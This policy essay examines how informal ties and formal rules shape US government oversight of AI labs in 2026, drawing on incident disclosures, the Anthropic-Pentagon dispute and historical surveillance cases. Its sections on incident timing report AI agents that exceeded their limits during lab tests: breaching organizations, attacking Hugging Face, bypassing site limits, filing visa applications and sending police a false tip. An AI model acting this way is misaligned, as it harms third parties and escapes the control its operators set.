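In early August officials briefed invited companies on the framework that puts the June order into practice, but did not publish it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics feared Washington was quietly choosing who would get a head start. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bipartisan bill to put federal oversight under civilian leadership, said that AI governance belonged in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The final text also had no process for reporting incidents to the public, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting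 guidelines* (2026).

The White House accord of September 29 was the third channel. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. They promised internal controls, audits and regular meetings to agree on best practices, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. None of these reported commitments is a promise to tell the government when a model does something it should not.

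Through these channels, officials can learn what a nearly finished model can do or whether a company has sound controls. But most of the 2026 incidents happened earlier, during the labs' own tests. The model that apparently submitted visa applications to the State Department was an unreleased research model, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. A lab that fully honored the 30-day arrangement would have had no reason to mention the incident.

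### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, five days after the accord. On the day of the accord he had told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications, hence the name. Jay Clayton, who leads the group, once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government, Hindustan Times reports. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence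 director Jay Clayton* (2026).

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. That started a 120-day period ending on February 12, 2027. The task force's report must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation.

Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, Kupor leads one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson leads one on law enforcement, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael is to develop ways for labs to give the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, oversee work on carrying out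 the accord. Sacks will lead a study of the risks by the president's science advisers.

The White House account of the meeting mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules. The next day NIST, NSA and the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which gives labs ten voluntary practices. They begin with technical controls and end with reports to the people affected, the government and the public.

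The agencies also had to define what labs should report. They define a control incident as an event in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight, even if no one outside the lab is affected. The definition excludes cases where an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, as Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The agencies also want reports of near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident without becoming one.

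At a second reported meeting, on November 12, Michael described progress on national reporting standards. The Justice Department's task force is now the main contact between prosecutors and Clayton's group, according to the law firm Bracewell. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that the accord's signatories told officials in early December that they would also set up internal control teams by the end of the year.

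### When the labs knew

The table gives the timing of five incidents or groups of incidents. Where a date is unclear, the lab may still have told an agency privately.

| Incident | When it happened | When the lab knew | When those affected knew | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | By July 16 | July 16, from Hugging Face |
| Anthropic models breach three organizations | From April | Apparently in July | Unclear | July 30, from Anthropic |
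| OpenAI agents probe US government sites | Summer | Unclear | Unclear | By September 25, from OpenAI |
| Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9, from Anthropic; the police published their own account |
| Anthropic model submits visa applications | May to August, or partly in 2025 | Unclear; review began in July | October 8 | October 9, from Anthropic |

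OpenAI could not have warned anyone promptly about the attack on Hugging Face because it didn't know its agents were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the technical report it published in August. Paul Nakasone, who was on OpenAI's board and its safety committee at the time, could not have told the government what the company had not yet discovered, however willing he was to help.

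OpenAI and other companies later disclosed a series of similar breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. In some cases, independent researchers with no board seat or government rank found the problem first by looking at what the agents had done.

OpenAI reported two more breaches within hours of the August briefing on the White House framework, according to Semafor. The company may have told officials at or before the briefing, in which case personal contact would have let them know shortly before the public did. They may equally have found out at the same time as the public.

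Anthropic found most of its cases by reviewing transcripts of past tests, which it began doing in July. It concentrated first on cybersecurity evaluations and later widened the search to any test in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the company briefed the White House and notified every government agency involved. Anthropic judged the new cases much less serious than the breaches it had reported on July 30 and September 9. No one processed the visa applications, and the State Department said its systems were never compromised.

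Accounts of the visa case give different dates for the applications. MeriTalk, citing The New York Times, places all 20 between May and August 2026. The conservative site PJ Media, in *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), cites a State Department official who dated 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. Anthropic told officials about the applications on October 8, according to PJ Media. The department therefore learned of at least one application more than four months after the model submitted it. If the official is right about the year, it learned of the other 19 after about fourteen months.

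Reports of the Anthropic cases describe written disclosures, briefings and notices from the company. None describes a former official, a cleared engineer or a reserve officer passing on the news. This is weaker evidence against the ties than it may appear, because an early private warning would rarely become public. If a lab employee called an old colleague and the two dealt with a problem quietly, the case would not be in the table.

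### Washington, Philadelphia and Canberra

If personal ties speed up disclosure, governments with such ties should hear sooner than those without. Anthropic's October disclosures allow a small comparison. Philadelphia's police department has no equivalent of Anthropic's national security council, yet Anthropic told the police on October 7, a day before it told the State Department.

Anthropic found both cases in the same review and published them together, so the comparison holds some things constant. Neither notice came more than two days before publication, which suggests that Anthropic's publication schedule influenced the timing more than its relationship with either recipient did.

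The comparison has confounding factors too. The company may have identified the police tip before the visa forms or found it easier to confirm. Its dealings with the administration had been hostile since early 2026, so this was a poor year to look for the benefits of good relations with the government. A false statement about an unsolved homicide may have seemed more urgent than incomplete forms that nobody had processed.

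Australia would provide a different comparison, because agents also reached its Medicare portal in 2026 and Canberra has far fewer personal ties to American labs than Washington has. But even a long delay in telling Canberra would not show that Washington's ties had worked. American officials can restrict a lab's exports, cancel its contracts and prosecute it at home, while Australian officials have much less power over a company based in California. A lab might therefore call Washington first out of fear, whether or not it had former officials on its board.

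Other explanations would be hard to rule out. A health portal holds more sensitive information than many public websites, so a lab might tell its operator sooner or spend longer with lawyers first. The two countries' intelligence services work closely together, and Canberra could hear from Washington before the lab. A prompt notice to Canberra would be easier to interpret, because it would show that a government can learn of an incident without a network of former officials inside the company.

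### Why officials considered compulsory reporting

On October 9, the day after Anthropic contacted the State Department, the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities and repair any harm. The force said the process was "not optional", according to PJ Media, but named no penalty for failing to report. In a later message, its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to Stan.

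Clayton then cited the visa applications as an example of why the force was considering a legal requirement. He told an interviewer on October 17 that Americans wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat", and that a company was responsible if its product hacked a website. The force had told Anthropic to help the affected organizations fix their systems and prevent a repeat. In this case officials could act within a day of hearing about the problem, but they had depended on Anthropic to find it and decide when to tell them.

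Clayton is especially well placed to judge whether informal ties keep the state informed. He runs the intelligence agencies, his staff can talk to cleared employees at the labs, and he was already leading a dialogue with the companies. If he had been learning everything he needed through those contacts, he would have had less reason to consider compelling the labs to report. But he also had a political reason to look firm, because AI had become a volatile issue in the midterm elections, then less than three weeks away.

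The Philadelphia case shows how little face-to-face contact can reveal. Anthropic discovered the false tip on September 28. Amodei was at the White House the next day to sign the accord, but the company did not tell the police until nine days after the discovery. Amodei may not have known about the tip, and a company needs time to check what happened before it alarms a police department. Still, his meeting with the president did not get the news to the city any sooner.

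A reporting law would have had a limited effect in that case. The police complained of a two-month delay "in detecting and reporting the incident". The model submitted the tip on July 18, and Anthropic took 72 days to discover it and another 9 to tell the department. A duty to report within a day of discovery would have saved about 8 of the 81 days. To shorten the rest, a law would have to require labs to monitor their agents closely during tests. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend such monitoring, but no lab has to follow their advice.

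The European Union already requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. Some American states have also passed reporting laws, but Axios found that they did not cover an event like the attack on Hugging Face. California's law, for example, treats a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A federal law with the same definition would not have required anyone to tell officials about the visa forms.

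Near misses are a stronger argument for compulsory reports. A former official might hear about one strange result from a friend, but a regulator that received similar reports from every lab could see which controls fail repeatedly and which usually catch the problem. Hoefer adds that such a record could show insurers and standards bodies which precautions work, and help courts and policymakers tell foreseeable failures from new ones. He says the main obstacle is that a plaintiff or prosecutor could use a candid report against the company, since it may reveal what engineers knew and when.

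Clayton has said the FTC or the Justice Department would act against wrongdoing involving AI. A lab that reported an incident to Clayton's office would therefore be reporting it to a colleague of the officials who might bring a case against the lab. At the November meeting, members of the force discussed letting operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a software vendor's account, says the force has also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents.

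Such protection would work much like the confidential reporting system for pilots. It would also help personal contacts, because a lab's lawyers would have less reason to stop an engineer from calling a government expert. But the government would have to grant it formally and decide its scope. Broad immunity could leave people harmed by a model with less evidence and no remedy, but nervous companies might still stay silent if the immunity were narrow.

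The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects some of this sharing. It lets businesses exchange information about digital threats with each other and the government, and shields defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules. The law was due to expire in December 2026, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). Without it, company lawyers could stop the sharing even if engineers and officials trusted each other completely.

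## Who prevails when a lab and the government disagree

Officials who learn of a problem at a lab still have to get the lab to act on it. Personal contact can make the lab more likely to agree, but whether informal ties can replace formal control depends on what happens when it refuses. Two disagreements between Anthropic and the US government in 2026 provide a test. In February, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude in ways the company would not permit. In June, officials wanted the company to hold back models it had decided to release.

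### A supplier with Top Secret clearance

By the end of 2025 Anthropic had almost every kind of tie except an executive in Detachment 201. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in one of the resulting lawsuits. Intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had their own version, Claude Gov. The Defense Department granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the department signed a $200 million agreement with Anthropic, a month before the company announced its advisory council.

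Anthropic's terms of use for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets on their own. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude Gov or switch the model off. The lab still prevailed for about two years, as officials worked under both exclusions without the public hearing about it. Lin found no sign before March 2026 that the department saw Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

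### "All lawful uses"

In the fall of 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself. He and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses for three months. Meanwhile, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

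The Pentagon had a serious argument, since military commanders answer to elected leaders for their decisions and suppliers do not. Michael declared in court papers that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception, which would hardly work during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, stresses the uncertainty created when the maker of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. But a buyer with that worry can choose another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to one.

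Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, then gave it until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the department needed it.

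Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He never used the Defense Production Act.

Michael and Amodei kept negotiating and nearly reached a deal. On March 2 Michael wrote the memorandum that justified the designation, calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of March 4 he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". Anthropic received its formal designation letter the same day. Michael may have regarded the designation as a bargaining tool, or he may have been unable to stop it once the president and the secretary had committed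 themselves in public. Either way, a good working relationship between two negotiators did not protect the company from a decision made above their level.

### Two statutes, two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. One law, passed in 2010, lets the department exclude a supplier because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. On August 27 Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them, and had denied it a fair hearing. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

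The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled, two to one, that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. The majority said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic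 as supply chain risk*.

The majority's reading could apply to any lab, because all of them train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic made a similar point when it asked the full court to rehear the case, warning that American companies would risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration answered that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had apparently not ruled on the request by early December. Morse expects it to take the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

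Former officials can lend their authority to a lab that is fighting the government, as some did in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. Retired senior officers, former service secretaries and former national-security officials filed briefs supporting the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, joined them in October, according to Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026).

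### What each side got

The Pentagon did not get Claude on its own terms, and Anthropic lost it as a willing customer. On November 20 Michael told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk and that the department did not use Claude for war activities, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. Those bans would be much broader than the two exclusions Lin found the company had insisted on. The military had nevertheless used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

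The contract was small compared with Anthropic's other revenue, but the punishment threatened much more. More than a hundred worried business customers contacted the company, and it told the court that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Lin suspended the measures on March 26, which prevented most of that damage. Anthropic's clearance, council and friends in the agencies did not prevent the punishment, but the company could hold out because it had civilian customers and access to a court.

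Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create risks for everyone involved. Federal contractors that built products on Claude now face possible breaches of contract and interrupted service. This gives other suppliers a reason to avoid a similar dispute, even though the exclusion covers only the Defense Department's work.

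Some working relationships survived. On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would share its Mythos model with selected organizations for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners free access. Ten days after the announcement, Amodei had talks at the White House that were productive, according to the court record. According to news reports, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use the model. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so part of the department was reportedly using a new Anthropic model while the department's leaders called the company a threat.

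The Mythos case cannot show whether informal ties would have moved a lab that objected, because both sides wanted the same thing. It does offer some support for such ties, since officials and company staff who knew each other carried on with useful work during a public feud. But Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and agencies would probably have wanted it even without those ties. Anthropic also had a strong motive to help while its lawsuits were pending.

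### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to put models on the department's classified network. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the deal ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. These exclusions were close to Anthropic's. OpenAI relied on existing law and Pentagon policy to define the limits, and on keeping the models in its own cloud, with its own safety systems and cleared staff in place. Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked.

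The companies differed most over who would decide doubtful cases. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would hold even if the government's lawyers found a use legal. OpenAI's limits depend partly on what the law and the department's own policy allow. OpenAI drew heavy criticism for the terms, and within days its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the announcement. OpenAI and the department then added explicit language against domestic surveillance of Americans and agreed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate contract modification.

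Neither Paul Nakasone, who sits on OpenAI's board, nor Kevin Weil, an Army Reserve officer who was then an OpenAI executive, is known to have influenced the agreement. OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to take the place Anthropic had just lost. jhallard assumes that no lab starts out both willing and at the frontier, so in his analysis the government must either improve a willing lab that is behind or force a resistant leading lab to comply. OpenAI was close to being both willing and at the frontier, so Hegseth could give up on Anthropic without giving up advanced AI. This may explain why he dropped the Defense Production Act threat.

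### The order against Fable 5

In June, by contrast, officials asked Anthropic to hold back its new models, and it refused. The company released Fable 5 on June 9 after government testing. The Cairo Review reports that the government believed it knew of a jailbreak but gave Anthropic no evidence or specifics. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions.

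The warning reportedly came from Amazon Web Services, whose parent company is one of Anthropic's large investors. No account attributes it to a former official, a cleared engineer or a director. A supplier that can see for itself how customers use a model may learn more about the model's weaknesses than a board member does, and it is less obliged to keep them confidential.

After the request failed, the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic, which had resisted the Pentagon for three months, shut off both models for everyone on the day it received the order. Violating export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, and the company had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign. Congress also exempted decisions under the 2018 export-control act from the law that lets courts strike down arbitrary agency actions, so Anthropic's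 strongest arguments against Hegseth would have been harder to make against Commerce.

Commerce eased the block on Mythos 5 on June 26, at most 17 days after imposing it, and later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5. No court forced it to do either. Presidential advisers had driven the decision, so a lab that relied on its relations with the testing agency would not have been dealing with the people responsible. According to The Cairo Review, several AI executives reportedly concluded from the episode that the government now expects early access to advanced models and continuous consultation around major launches, although participation in the pre-release scheme is formally voluntary.

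The Pentagon and Commerce cases also show that a government can stop a lab from supplying a model more easily than it can force the lab to supply the model the government wants. A letter was enough to take Fable 5 off the market, but in the conflict jhallard imagines, staff working under compulsion take twice as long as usual to train the refusals out of Claude. Persuasion matters more when officials need a lab's active help, so the failure of Anthropic's ties in the Pentagon dispute did the most to weaken the argument for informal ties.

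### The disputes that stay private

These cases are a biased sample, because disputes become public mostly after private persuasion has failed. If an official calls a friendly director and the lab quietly changes its plans, there is no news story or court opinion to study. The public cases will therefore make informal ties look weak even if they usually work.

Suppose officials and labs disagree 40 times in a year, and newspapers report four of those disagreements, all cases where informal ties failed to get the government its way. If ties settled 30 of the other 36 in the government's favor and officials dropped their demands in the remaining six, ties succeeded 75 percent of the time. If ties settled only five and officials gave up in 31, the success rate was 12.5 percent. Newspaper readers would see the same four failures either way, so those failures are weak evidence against ties, but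 the gap in reporting gives no reason to assume that the other 36 cases were successes.

Anthropic's lawsuit revealed a little about such private dealings. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no evidence that the agency was dissatisfied. The public knows about this mostly because government lawyers later cited it against the company. The emails between Amodei and Michael show that Anthropic also dropped most of its restrictions during the private talks. If it had dropped the last two, the Pentagon would have won the whole argument without a public dispute.

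A lab's quiet agreement with the government doesn't prove that informal ties produced it. Good relations may have helped persuade OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the company had also just watched a competitor lose its newest products. Lin thought it plausible that officials would have made a quiet deal with Anthropic after punishing it in public. An outsider who saw only that deal might have credited good relations rather than the punishment.

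### Telegrams and telephone records

An older case shows that such cooperation can stay hidden for decades. During the Second World War, American telegraph companies gave military censors access to international messages. In August 1945 the Army asked the three main companies, RCA, ITT and Western Union, to continue in peacetime, and they agreed against their lawyers' advice. The NSA took over the program, later called Project SHAMROCK, when the agency was founded in 1952. Couriers collected copies of telegrams, and later magnetic tapes, without a warrant. By the early 1970s NSA analysts were reviewing about 150,000 messages a month. The program ended in May 1975, while Congress was investigating the intelligence agencies, and a Senate committee under Frank Church published an account of it.

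The arrangement depended on personal assurances. The companies worried about prosecution, so in December 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal met their leaders and told them the Truman administration would protect them. He said he could not bind his successors, and in 1949 the companies sought the same promise from the next defense secretary. By then RCA's telegraph business was run by Harry Ingles, a retired general who, in a career resembling Nakasone's, had been the Army's chief signal officer during the war. His company gave the government what it wanted, but the surviving account does not show that his background was the reason, since ITT and Western Union also complied.

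In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required the government to get orders from a special court for foreign intelligence surveillance inside the United States. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to collect messages and telephone records without such orders. Large telephone companies cooperated. According to a draft report by the NSA's inspector general that Edward Snowden leaked, two companies contacted the agency and asked how they could help.

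Qwest, a carrier that served 14 western states, refused the NSA's request. According to his lawyer, chief executive Joseph Nacchio asked whether the agency had a warrant or other legal process and declined when he learned it had none. Nacchio held a security clearance and sat on the president's advisory committee on telecommunications security, so he was as well connected as any executive the NSA approached. Later, while defending himself against insider-trading charges, he claimed that the government had retaliated by withholding classified contracts from Qwest. Nobody has proved that claim, and a jury convicted him of insider trading in 2007.

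Reporters exposed the program in 2005 and 2006, and customers filed about forty lawsuits against the companies. In 2008 Congress passed a law that ended most of the lawsuits by protecting companies if the government had told them their help was lawful. It also let the government compel companies to help surveil foreigners abroad. Yahoo had already fought a similar demand under a temporary 2007 law. It lost in a secret court after the government asked for fines of $250,000 a day, and the public did not learn the details until 2014.

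| Case | Ties | Demand | Instrument | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph companies, 1945–1975 | Wartime cooperation; a retired general at RCA | Copies of international telegrams | Personal assurances | Companies complied for three decades |
| Qwest, from 2001 | Executive with a clearance and an advisory seat; classified contracts | Telephone records without a court order | Request | Qwest refused |
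| Yahoo, 2007–2008 | No known role | Foreign users' messages | Legal directive, threat of fines | Yahoo complied after losing in court |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, from late 2025 | Facility clearance, contract, advisory council | Claude for all lawful uses | Threat of the Defense Production Act, two designations | Anthropic kept its exclusions and lost the customer; courts split |
| OpenAI and the Pentagon, February 2026 | Retired general on the board, reserve officer, contract | All lawful uses on a classified network | Contract | OpenAI agreed, with stated limits |
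| Mythos, April 2026 | Existing contacts with agencies | Government use of the model | Voluntary access | Agencies reportedly used it |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Testing before release | Hold the models back | Request, then export order | Anthropic refused the request and obeyed the order |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Same as OpenAI's above | Limit the release | Request, after the order against Anthropic | OpenAI agreed |

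### A precedent for each view

SHAMROCK is the best evidence for the view that informal ties are enough. The government got thirty years of cooperation from private companies without buying them or passing a law. But handing over copies of telegrams was easy for the companies and took only a few trusted employees. Removing a model's refusals would involve many researchers, and some of them would object. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, although their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. A lab would find it much harder to keep such an arrangement secret, even for a year.

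The Qwest case supports the view that informal ties cannot replace formal powers. One executive with a security clearance and an advisory post could leave a gap in the government's coverage by raising legal questions. Because cooperation was voluntary, the NSA could only accept his refusal or find some way to punish him. Yahoo also objected, but a court could order it to comply. The companies had their own reason to prefer formal rules, since lawsuits over the voluntary program could have cost them enormous sums. An AI lab that gives the government something its customers would resent may likewise come to want a written order to show a judge.

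Critics who worry about independence can point to the documented case of the telegraph companies, which broke their legal duty to keep messages private because officials asked. The customers who were harmed could not have known, and public attention to the companies' boards would not have revealed it. The 2008 law adds to the problem because it protected the companies that had cooperated and gave nothing to the one that had refused. An executive who remembers that has less reason to ask an official for a warrant, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 is another reason to stay quiet.
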